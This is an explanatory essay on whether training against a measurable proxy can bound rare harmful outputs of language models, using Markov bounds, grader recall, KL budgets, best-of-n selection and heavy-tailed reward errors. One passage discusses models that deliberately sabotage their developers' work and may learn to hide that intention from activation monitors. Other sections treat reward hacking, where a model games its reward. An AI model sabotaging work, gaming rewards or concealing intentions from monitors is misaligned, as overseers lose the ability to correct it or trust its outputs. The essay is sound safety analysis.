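# How far training on a measurable signal controls rare unsafe behaviour in learned systems

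## What is trained, what is feared and what a bound would say

In machine learning, a developer picks a number that a computer can calculate for each thing the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to improve that number on average. For a model that predicts text, the number is a loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next word. For a chat assistant, the number is often a reward based on grades that people or other models give its answers, and training makes well-graded answers more common. Each adjustment is small, so the number has to be available many thousands of times.

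The outcomes people fear most are much rarer than the measurements used in training. An assistant might behave well through a million conversations and in the next one explain how to make a poisonous gas. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the concern that training for good average performance can leave the probability of rare and very harmful outputs more or less uncontrolled. How much we can prove about these rare outputs from the plentiful training measurements is mostly a question of probability theory, and answering it requires a few definitions.

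### Proxy, harmful event, failure probability, exposure

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on graded answers. The grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. That score is the proxy, the measurable quantity on which the developer trains or selects the system.

The harmful event is the outcome whose probability we want to bound, here an answer with workable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Its definition must be independent of the proxy. If "harmful" simply meant "scored low", a high average score would guarantee safety by definition. The Alignment Research Center separates the two by assuming a separate "catastrophe detector" that inspects each output, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to build one with the properties the argument needs.

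The results depend heavily on how failure is defined. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran the same 90 safety-related prompts 100 times each on two models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS. Counting answers that merely failed to refuse as well raised the ratio to eleven, and also counting gibberish answers lowered it to two and a half.

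The failure probability, p, is the chance that one interaction, drawn from a stated distribution, produces the harmful event. A distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often, and p is undefined without one. To get a numerical answer, we therefore have to ask how often a model fails on a particular mix of questions, rather than whether it is safe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts push twelve models into severe overuse of computing resources, and its estimates vary substantially across both models and mixes of prompts.

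A language model usually samples its answers, so it may respond differently to the same query twice. The probability p therefore averages over both the queries that arrive and the answers the model samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour. Averaging this over the distribution of queries gives p. A p of one in a million could mean that every query carries the same tiny risk, or that one query in a million produces the behaviour every time. Ordinary users would see failures at the same rate in both cases, but in the second, a malicious user who found the query once could produce the behaviour at will.

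Exposure, N, is the number of interactions the deployed system will have over the period considered. Jones and colleagues say typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

### How an average hides rare harm

An average score is a very poor way to detect rare dangerous behaviour, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose two assistants average 0.9 on ordinary answers. Assistant A never gives dangerous instructions, so its p is zero. Assistant B gives them once in a million interactions, and the grader catches every case and scores it 0, which lowers B's average to 0.8999991. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, each assistant would need roughly 400 billion graded answers before the gap between the averages reached twice its sampling error. Watching for the dangerous instructions directly would turn up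 a case in about every million of B's answers.

The average score can also be higher for the assistant that fails. If B is slightly more helpful on ordinary answers, by a thousandth of a point, it has the higher average, and a developer who chooses by average score will choose B.

Real models show something like this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round refusals, to five open-weight models with safety training. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

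Neither figure is a p for ordinary use, since ordinary users do not send harmful requests 10,000 times each. Grader errors also matter with this many answers per request. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm. Even so, one answer per request could not distinguish harm that never occurs from harm that seldom does. Testing on realistic traffic instead of harmful requests does not remove this difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common behaviours are under deployment-like prompts, loses resolution once events become rare enough.

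### From a probability to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is N times p, averaged over many imagined deployments of the same size. This holds even if one failure makes another more likely, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Broadwater assumes that failures are independent, which is stricter than necessary.

The chance of at least one failure takes another line of reasoning. One interaction passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one fails is what remains, 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a p of one in a million:

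| Exposure N | Expected failures, Np | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |

A test of a thousand interactions would almost surely look clean, and a deployment of a billion would almost surely not be.

People often treat the last two columns, the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one, as the same. Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote on the million-query case. The two are nearly equal while Np is far below 1, but they differ by the time Np reaches 1, when about 37% of such deployments would see no failure and some of the others would see two or three.

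Jones and colleagues use a more general version for queries that differ in risk, which multiplies the queries' chances of passing and subtracts the product from 1. This version also assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster, for example because a news story leads thousands of people to ask the same odd question, the expected number of failures, Np, stays the same. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, but when failures do occur, there are more of them.

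### Four steps from a training signal to a claim about harm

All this arithmetic assumes that p is known, but a developer has only scores. Getting from those scores to a statement about harm in use requires four steps.

1. *From proxy to harm on the same outputs.* High scores on a set of answers have to imply that few of those same answers were harmful. A grader who likes clear chemistry explanations and misses the recipe inside one breaks this step.
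2. *From the model before optimisation to the model after it.* Suppose the developer checked that scores track harm on the answers of the reference policy, the model as it stood before the training in question. Training then shifts the model towards whatever scores well, which includes any harmful answers that the grader happens to like.
3. *From a sample to the whole test distribution.* The developer has examined some finite number of answers, and p concerns all the answers the model could give on that mix of inputs.
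4. *From test to deployment.* Users may ask different things, in different proportions, with different tools connected.

Strength in one move does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a developer has shown that p is at most one in a million on the test distribution. If some kinds of question turn up to 50 times as often in deployment as in the test, the developer can conclude only that p is at most one in 20,000 in deployment, however careful the sampling was.

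In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute lay out a similar chain of claims for an AI research agent trained through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The chain has four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play; best play means the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small during deployment; and the deployment can tolerate errors at that rate.

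The claim that good play means few mistakes corresponds to the move from proxy to harm, and the claim about continued training corresponds to the move from test to deployment. Sampling hardly features, because in Buhl and colleagues' design a debate assesses every answer in deployment too. The claim that the deployment can tolerate errors has no counterpart in the list above. It concerns how much damage one error does, which matters a good deal for rare harm. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with present techniques.

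### What sort of statement is it?

Someone who reports on a model's rare failures may be making any of four different claims, which are easy to confuse because each can be summarised as "the risk is very low".

An upper confidence bound is a statement such as "p is below one in 100,000, at 95% confidence". The 95% describes the procedure, which over many uses gives a bound below the true p at most 5% of the time. A valid bound can still be useless if it is far above any risk that people would accept, and even a test with no failures gives a bound above zero.

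A point estimate is a single best guess, such as "p is about two in ten million". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to produce such estimates for small language models when the probability is too low for random sampling to find a single case. A point estimate is much better than no number, but the true probability may be higher. When Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a larger deployment, their main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. That error rate is respectable for a forecast but unacceptable for a 95% upper bound, which should be too low at most 5% of the time.

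A found example is a specific question together with the dangerous answer the model gave to it. It proves that the model can fail, so p is above zero on any distribution that includes that question, but it doesn't show how far above. Each harmful answer that Angell and colleagues found among 10,000 samples is a found example, and none of them shows how often the public will encounter one. A search that finds nothing proves even less. The Alignment Research Center objects to relying on such searches because the space of inputs is too large to search thoroughly.

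Under a worst-case guarantee, the assistant never produces the harmful event on any input in a stated set. If the guarantee holds, p is zero on every distribution over that set, so the result carries over from test to deployment as long as users stay inside the set. Sampling cannot establish this, because an untested input could be the exception. A language model that samples freely from its usual probabilities also gives every possible text, including dangerous instructions, some chance above zero, so Assistant A, with its p of exactly zero, is an idealisation. A literal guarantee would need a filter or a restricted way of choosing words. Without either, the best available guarantee is a tiny upper bound on the elicitation probability of each query.

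### Low stakes and high stakes

How strong a safety claim needs to be depends on how much harm one failure would do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with dividing the difficulty of alignment into two parts. The first is giving a good training signal for actions that people struggle to judge. The second, which remains even with a perfect signal, is making sure the system gets things right every time, or very nearly, between one round of training and the next.

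Christiano isolates the first part by imagining a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can't matter much. For example, if an assistant sometimes recommends a dull film, its developer notices the complaints and trains on them, and the losses in the meantime are small.

Buhl and colleagues restate the formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the aim is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of at most some constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero: at a million decisions it is a constant times a thousandth of ρk. (The standard proofs of such bounds need a convex loss, one with no false valleys for training to get stuck in, and neural networks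 do not have that.)

The scheme assumes that ρk is small compared with everything at stake, which is false in a high-stakes setting. A single decision may do damage that no later training repairs, and a formula that guarantees a small average loss in the long run does not rule out such damage early on. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once, and so measures a learning algorithm by two numbers, the probability of catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) adopts this separation between average performance and catastrophic failure, and adds that a failure can escape training because it is rare enough, even if the inputs do not change.

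The stakes of a deployment depend partly on how it is designed. Buhl and colleagues argue that their research agent could count as low-stakes because it works in an offline datacentre that its operators wipe regularly, which limits how far the effects of one bad action can spread. Answers that an assistant gives directly to the public cannot be wiped in this way. If it gives someone harmful instructions, retraining can stop it from giving them again, but that person will still have them.

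That puts the question of rare harm in the high-stakes half of Christiano's division. For the dull film recommendation, the relevant figure is Np times the harm from each mistake, so a better average is a real improvement. When an event must not happen even once, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one. Ziegler, asked on the podcast how low that risk should be, gave no number per action and said only that it has to be very, very low. Keeping the chance of any failure under 1% across a billion independent interactions requires p to be below about one in a hundred billion.

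## What a low training loss implies about harm

The relationship between the proxy and harm is easiest to study when everything else is fixed. Suppose that training has finished, the model no longer changes, and the inputs come from one fixed distribution. Suppose also that the developer knows the model's true mean loss on that distribution, not just a sample estimate. How low must p then be?

### The simplest bound

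Say the loss is never negative and every harmful output costs at least c. Harmful outputs are a share p of all outputs, so they alone add at least c × p to the mean loss, and the other outputs add zero or more. The mean loss is therefore at least cp, which gives

p ≤ mean loss / c.

This is Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory. With a mean loss of 0.01 and c = 5, p is at most 0.002, or one in 500. No tighter bound follows from those two numbers alone, because a model whose harmless outputs all had a loss of zero and whose harmful outputs all had a loss of 5 would have a p of exactly 0.002.

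The bound is much weaker for the graded assistants described earlier. Their scores run from 0 to 1, so if we take the loss to be 1 minus the score, no output can have a loss above 1. Assistant B averaged about 0.9, so its mean loss is about 0.1 and its p is at most 10%. Its actual p was one in a million, so the bound is correct but 100,000 times too high.

Certifying a p of one in a million with c = 5 would require a mean loss of 0.000005 or less, which is usually lower than any model can achieve. A model that predicts fair coin flips has an expected loss of at least 0.69 nats per flip, and ordinary text also contains many words that the preceding text does not determine. With graded answers, grading errors can push the loss above the limit. If a grader accidentally marks down one good answer in a thousand by 0.1, this adds 0.0001 to the mean loss, which is twenty times the limit.

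Trained models also stay above the unavoidable minimum loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard decomposition to split this gap into three parts, which arise because the model cannot represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best settings. The third part can be negative, although the paper calls all three nonnegative, because stopping early can improve performance on new data. The total gap cannot be negative and in practice never reaches zero.

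A developer might try to tighten the Markov bound by making c, the loss on a harmful output, enormous. Suppose c is 5 million, the probability p of a harmful output is one in a million, and ordinary outputs have a loss of 0.01. The true mean loss is then 5.01, and the bound on p is almost exact. But the developer has to estimate that mean from a sample, and a thousand outputs will almost certainly include no harmful one. The sample average will then be 0.01, and dividing it by 5 million gives an estimated upper bound on p of two in a billion, which is 500 times too low. The huge penalty tightens the bound only because nearly all of the mean loss then comes from harmful outputs, which the sample almost certainly misses.

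### Subtracting the loss that no model can remove

If most of a mean loss of 0.01 is unavoidable, one might subtract the unavoidable part and bound harm by what remains. Statisticians have worked out when this is valid for classification, where the errors to be bounded are wrong yes-or-no answers.

A filter might give each answer a score, positive for "dangerous" and negative for "safe". The developer cares about the error rate, the share of answers the filter labels wrongly. Minimising that rate directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model, so developers train on a surrogate, a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. Common surrogates depend on the margin, m, which is the score when the right label is "dangerous" and minus the score when the right label is "safe". A negative margin means the filter's label is wrong. The hinge loss is 1 − m, or zero once m exceeds 1.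 The truncated quadratic loss is the square of the hinge loss, and the exponential loss is e^(−m).

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, related the two quantities. Call the gap between the filter's error rate and the lowest achievable one its excess error, and define excess loss in the same way for the surrogate. They proved that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

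where ψ is a function that can be worked out from the surrogate. The inequality holds for every filter and every distribution of answers.

| Surrogate | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 | Excess loss needed to certify an excess error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 1% | one in a million |
| Truncated quadratic | θ² | 10% | one in a trillion |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | about 14% | about half of one in a trillion |

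These figures cannot be improved without further assumptions. For any level of excess error, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution on two inputs, and a filter for it, that come arbitrarily close to equality.

The inequality is informative only if the surrogate is "classification-calibrated": wherever one label is more likely than the other, forcing the filter to give the wrong verdict must raise the lowest surrogate loss it can reach. A convex surrogate meets this condition if its curve has a single, negative slope at a margin of zero. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails because it has a kink at that point, even though the loss always increases as the margin gets worse. For an answer that is dangerous with probability 60%, the score that minimises this loss is exactly zero. That score favours neither verdict, so even perfect training on such a loss could leave the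 errors in place.

Even with a calibrated surrogate, the theorem bounds only the average error over all traffic. Suppose the filter is wrong about every answer on one obscure toxin, and such answers make up one millionth of the traffic. If their labels are clear-cut, these mistakes add one millionth to the excess error. With an excess hinge loss of 0.01, the bound allows ten thousand blind spots of that size.

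Disputed answers add even less. If 51% of qualified labellers would call an answer dangerous, passing it is wrong 51% of the time and blocking it is wrong 49% of the time, so passing it adds only two percentage points of excess error on that answer. A filter could pass many such answers and still have low excess error. Mistakes count in full when every answer has one clear label. The unavoidable loss is then zero, and any mistake has a loss of at least 1 under all three surrogates, which gives the Markov bound with c = 1 again.

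### Harm that costs nothing extra

Both bounds depend on harmful outputs having a higher loss than harmless ones. Suppose a model can answer each question with either a clear, harmless explanation or an equally clear one that contains a dangerous recipe, and the grader assigns each a loss of 0.1. A model that chooses the recipe with probability q has a mean loss of 0.1 and a failure probability p equal to q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, two models with the same mean loss can have any failure probabilities. The Markov bound still applies, but with c equal to 0.1 it gives only p ≤ 1.

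One unpenalised kind of harm is enough to cause this failure, because c is the smallest penalty given to any harmful output. If a grader gives every chemical recipe a penalty of 5 but adds none for working malware, a low mean loss limits the rate of recipes but places no useful limit on malware, or on harm as a whole. A developer can still make a narrower claim that names the kinds of harm the grader penalises.

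Maier and colleagues argue more generally that any formal objective leaves out part of what its developer wants, so a bound on excess loss does not carry over to the developer's real goal, and a model that is nearly optimal on the proxy could fall arbitrarily far short of that goal. The two-answer example proves that a large shortfall is possible, but not that it is likely. The likelihood depends on which of the equally scored models training produces and on how hard the developer optimises for the score, the subject of the next section.

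### Harm that the grader misses

More often, the grader penalises a kind of harm, but only when it detects it. Let p be the true rate of harmful outputs and r the grader's recall, the share of those outputs that it catches. The rate of caught harm is then r × p, so p is the caught rate divided by r. If a grader catches one harmful output per million interactions, the true rate is about 1.1 per million at 90% recall and 100 per million at 1% recall.

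Imperfect recall loosens the Markov bound by a factor of 1/r. Only the caught outputs are certain to have a loss of at least c, so the mean loss is at least c × r × p, and p is at most the mean loss divided by c × r. With a recall of 50%, the upper bound in the first example rises from 0.002 to 0.004. This correction would be small if developers knew r, but they do not.

To measure r, someone has to collect harmful outputs without relying on the grader. If chemists write or identify 200 dangerous answers and the grader flags 180, its recall is around 90% for answers like those. Recall may be quite different for other kinds of harm, so the caught rate for each kind has to be divided by that kind's own r. For a kind of harm that nobody has thought to label, r is unknown. If it is zero, the caught rate is also zero, whatever the true rate.

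Two graders can help estimate the total number of harmful answers, with the method ecologists use to count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. Suppose one grader catches 80 harmful answers, another catches 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first grader caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%, which suggests that its 80 catches came from a total of about 100. This assumes that the second grader's catches are a fair sample of all harmful answers. Two models trained on similar labels are likely to miss the same ones, and the estimate leaves out any that both always miss.

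False alarms make the measured rate of harm too high, but people can remove them by checking the flagged outputs. Finding the harmful outputs that the grader missed requires reading the ones it passed, and when harm is rare, that means reading millions of harmless answers. Studies that use a grader to count failures in deployment also leave out the failures it misses.

### How the training signal fades

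Suppose now that the grader catches every harmful output and the developer keeps training. Each harmful output brings a penalty, so p should fall, but penalties become rarer as it does. A toy model with a single adjustable number shows how this could work, though it doesn't describe any real network.

Let θ be that number, and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function, which turns any θ into a probability. The expected penalty is Cp, where C is the penalty for one harmful output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves θ downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the expected penalty, which is Cp(1 − p). A small change in θ in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the speed at which p falls:

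dp/dt = −Cp²(1 − p)².

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by their size. Once p is small, the right-hand side is close to −Cp², so p is roughly 1/(Ct). Each tenfold reduction in p therefore takes about ten times as much total training. With C = 1, p reaches one in a thousand at about t = 1,000 and one in a million at about t = 1,000,000. A deployment with a billion interactions might need p to be one in a hundred billion, which would take 100,000 times as long as reaching one in a million.

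Real training samples outputs instead of computing the expected penalty. In the same toy model, each harmful output sampled lowers θ by the penalty times the step size, however rare such outputs have become. If that product is 0.1, then 23 harmful outputs are enough to cut p tenfold, whether p starts at one in ten or one in a million. But harmful outputs appear less often as p falls, so the model has to produce about 90 million outputs to get from one in a million to one in ten million.

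The toy model leaves out at least two important effects, which change p in opposite directions. In a real network, training on common refusals may also suppress rare harmful answers, because both depend on many of the same parameters, and then p would fall faster than 1/(Ct). But if the harmful behaviour tends to occur with something that scores well, ordinary training pushes θ back up. If that push has a constant strength g, p stops falling near g/C, so a push one ten-thousandth as strong as C would hold p at about one in 10,000 indefinitely.

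*Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, an online essay about models that deliberately sabotage their developers' work, argues that removing some bad behaviour should take very few examples. It distinguishes learning from elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model already has. A model that sabotages on purpose already has the information it needs to behave well, so training only has to move it to a nearby way of behaving without the sabotage, not teach it what the developers want. The essay's author thinks it likely that the intention to sabotage has a clean representation in the network's internal activity, which would give training something definite to remove. The author also points to experiments in which elicitation needed extremely few examples.

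This is plausible for deliberate misbehaviour, and it fits the toy model's finding that a couple of dozen examples could make a large difference. It is less plausible for honest mistakes, such as an explanation that the model does not recognise as dangerous. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Training against bad actions makes further examples rarer, which brings back the waiting problem. One expensive remedy is to run an untrained copy of the model alongside the trained one to keep producing examples. Training might also teach the network to represent its intentions less clearly, and a detector may confuse sabotage with ordinary error. The essay assumes that a model has to do many bad things before the result is unacceptable, which gives developers a chance to catch some of them. When a single instance is too many, someone still has to find the first examples before the harm happens.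 Developers also can't infer the current value of p just from how quickly training lowers it.

### Counting mistakes instead of averaging loss

The bounds so far limit an average rate on some distribution. Online learning theory, which studies learners that improve as they go, instead bounds the total number of mistakes a learner ever makes. That total seems like the right quantity to bound when an event must not happen even once.

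Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considers a learner that receives one case at a time, predicts 0 or 1, and is then told the correct answer. One fixed rule from a known class determines all the correct answers. The halving algorithm keeps a list of every rule in the class that agrees with the answers so far, and predicts what most of them predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so a learner that starts with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases it sees and even if an adversary picks them.

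The guarantee places no limit on when the mistakes occur. Littlestone points out that the adversary could repeat one easy case any number of times before presenting unfamiliar ones. A learner could therefore make a billion correct predictions in a row and still make all 19 mistakes afterwards.

The halving algorithm does not always guarantee the fewest mistakes. Suppose an adversary plans the cases as a branching tree. Each branching point holds a case, with one branch for the answer 0 and one for the answer 1, and every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. The adversary can then declare every prediction wrong, follow the matching branch, and still end up with a rule that fits all the answers. Littlestone's dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. Littlestone proved that it equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can achieve.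 He also gave a strategy that achieves this bound, in which the learner predicts the answer whose surviving rules have the larger dimension, so that every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules.

One of Littlestone's examples, applied to safety, shows that a learner can have an excellent mistake bound and still get the harmful case wrong. Each rule in the example's class answers 1 for a single case and 0 for all others. Suppose the cases are a million possible passwords, exactly one of which makes a model produce something harmful. A learner that predicts "harmless" until it meets that password makes at most one mistake, which is on the harmful password itself. The dimension is therefore 1, although the halving argument allowed 19.

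Littlestone's dimension is also hard to calculate. In *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) assume that the whole class is available as a table, with a row for each case and a column for each rule. Exact calculation then takes about n^(log n) steps for a table of size n, which quickly becomes impractical. They show that even getting within some fixed percentage of the answer takes nearly as long, assuming that a standard logic problem called 3SAT needs exponential time. In *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, Manurangsi (2022) shows, under a somewhat stronger assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than log n. Since the dimension never exceeds about log n, always answering "1" is essentially as accurate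 as the best guarantee a fast algorithm can give.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply this to language models in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. They treat each possible response as a rule that species which tokens, or fragments of words, belong to it, and they collect the safe responses into a class. They treat a model answering a restricted request as an online learner that decides, token by token, what belongs to the safe response. The lowest limit it can guarantee on its number of mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the safe class. Because no fast algorithm approximates that dimension, they conclude that users cannot predict how many mistakes the model will make. Their theorem covers users who can only prompt the model and ask whether given tokens belong to given safe responses. Attackers under the same restrictions cannot predict the number of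 mistakes either, which Spelda and Stritecky see as an advantage for safety.

The step from the hardness theorem to language models is weak. The theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on *every* class of rules, but some classes, like the one with the passwords, have a dimension that is easy to find. Spelda and Stritecky do not show that the safe responses of any deployed model form a hard class. They ask GPT-4o and other models a question about the 2017 hardness paper and derive a mistake bound of 13 from the number of tokens in the preferred answer. But a complete tree of depth 13 needs 2^13, or 8,192, different responses, and a single 13-token sentence is only one. The learning setup also doesn't match ordinary use, because a deployed model gets no feedback after each token on whether its choice was correct.

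The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of harm. A harmless paraphrase of the preferred response might differ from it in dozens of tokens, while a dangerous response might differ only by a missing "not". An attacker needs only one harmful answer and doesn't have to calculate a dimension or plan the worst possible sequence to get it. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and in one of their trials a false hint in the prompt led GPT-4o to give a wrong answer.

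The hardness results rule out something narrower, which Manurangsi and Rubinstein describe as an efficient learner that can guarantee a concrete mistake bound for arbitrary classes. They add that an efficient learner might still do as well as the best possible one without being able to predict how many mistakes it will make. The results also don't prevent anyone from bounding p, which is a rate on a stated distribution. A developer can estimate that rate by drawing samples and counting failures, without knowing the dimension, which describes the worst sequence an adversary could devise.

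## What optimisation does to a bound that held before it

The bounds so far apply to a fixed model, but developers often optimise a model further after measuring it, by training it on a reward or by having it write several answers and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose the harmful event has probability p = one in a million under the reference policy and p′ after optimisation. How high p′ can go depends on how far the optimisation moves the model, and the limit we can prove depends on how we measure that distance.

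### Limits from the density ratio

An answer's density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If no answer has a ratio above B, then p′ ≤ Bp, because p′ is the sum of the new probabilities of the harmful answers, and each is at most B times its old value. This holds for any grader. For two simple kinds of optimisation, we know B in advance.

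Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the reference policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a reference action is harmful with probability p, the quantilizer's action is harmful with probability p′ ≤ p/q, because the probability that a reference action is both harmful and in the top fraction is at most p, and conditioning on the top fraction divides this by q. Picking from the top tenth can therefore raise the probability of harm from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the same limit for expected cost and reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

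Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n is harmful. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of this is at most np, which is 0.1% when n is 1,000 and p is one in a million. The density ratio of any single answer, meaning its probability under best-of-n divided by its reference probability, is also at most n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n returns a given answer with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a reference answer scores no higher than this one and G is the chance that it scores lower. That difference is at most n(F − G), and F − G is the answer's reference probability.

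A bad enough grader reaches these limits. If it scores every harmful answer above every harmless one, best-of-1,000 selection returns a harmful answer whenever at least one of the 1,000 samples is harmful, which happens 0.09995% of the time. If the grader instead scores every harmful answer below every harmless one, selection returns a harmful answer only when all 1,000 samples are harmful.

The guarantee weakens when harm takes several steps. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a quantilizer takes six actions in a row, each from the top tenth, and harm occurs exactly when all six come from the top tenth. The reference policy causes that harm once in a million runs, while the quantilizer causes it every time. The factor of ten applies to each action, so over six actions it becomes a factor of a million.

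Training a network's parameters has a similar problem within a single answer, because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 40 billion times more likely. A developer can calculate this ratio for any sampled answer, but B also has to cover answers that nobody has sampled. In practice, developers limit an average instead.

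### What a KL budget permits

The usual average is the KL divergence. For each answer the new policy might give, take the natural logarithm of its density ratio, and average over the new policy's answers:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the new policy, π₀ the reference policy and y an answer. The unit is the nat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity, β × KL, from the reward.

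To see what a KL budget implies about harm, sort all answers into two bins, harmful and harmless. The total KL equals the KL between the two policies' bin probabilities plus an average of the KL inside each bin. The second part is never negative, so

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

For p = one in a million, this gives:

| KL budget in nats | Highest p′ it permits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.2% |
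| 1 | about 9.5% |
| 5.9 | about 48% |
| 10 | about 76% |

The KL divergence of best-of-1,000 from the reference is at most 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For a coin toss, the true value never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The KL limit allows best-of-1,000 to be harmful 48% of the time, while the density-ratio limit allows 0.1%. Both limits are correct. Some policies within 5.9 nats of the reference are harmful 48% of the time, but best-of-1,000 is not one of them, and we cannot tell that from its KL alone.

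KL divergence is a poor way to control a rare event because it is an average, and a huge change to a few answers hardly moves it. Raising p, the probability of a harmful answer, from one in a million to 1% makes harmful answers 10,000 times more likely. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, but it counts for only 1% of the answers, so it adds 0.09 nats. The other answers become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.01 and leaves a total of about 0.08 nats. Starting from a much safer reference policy barely helps, since raising p from one in a trillion to 1% still requires only 0.22 nats. To guarantee that p at most doubles from one in a million, a developer would have to keep the KL below 0.0000004 nats, which leaves almost no room for training.

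RLHF also averages the KL over queries. An average of 0.1 nats could come from 10 nats on 1% of queries and zero on the rest, and the model could then answer that 1% harmfully 76% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The KL limit describes what a budget permits, but whether training comes near it depends on which answers the proxy rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error, and ask what happens to V when a developer maximises U under a KL penalty.

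The effect of optimisation on the bound depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

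Their construction takes the answers with a reward above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Those answers have rewards of at least t, so they add at least about c to the mean. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the probability of these answers rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the mean reward rises by about 15, and the KL is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the mean still rises by about 15, but the KL falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, the same construction would give a KL of around 10 nats at either threshold.

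When V is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero leaves its mean almost unchanged. The policy then earns an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole improvement disappears, not that a single disaster occurs. The construction still matters for rare harm, because it makes the extreme answers ten million times more likely when t = 1,000. If harmful answers are among them, p rises too, while the KL penalty barely changes.

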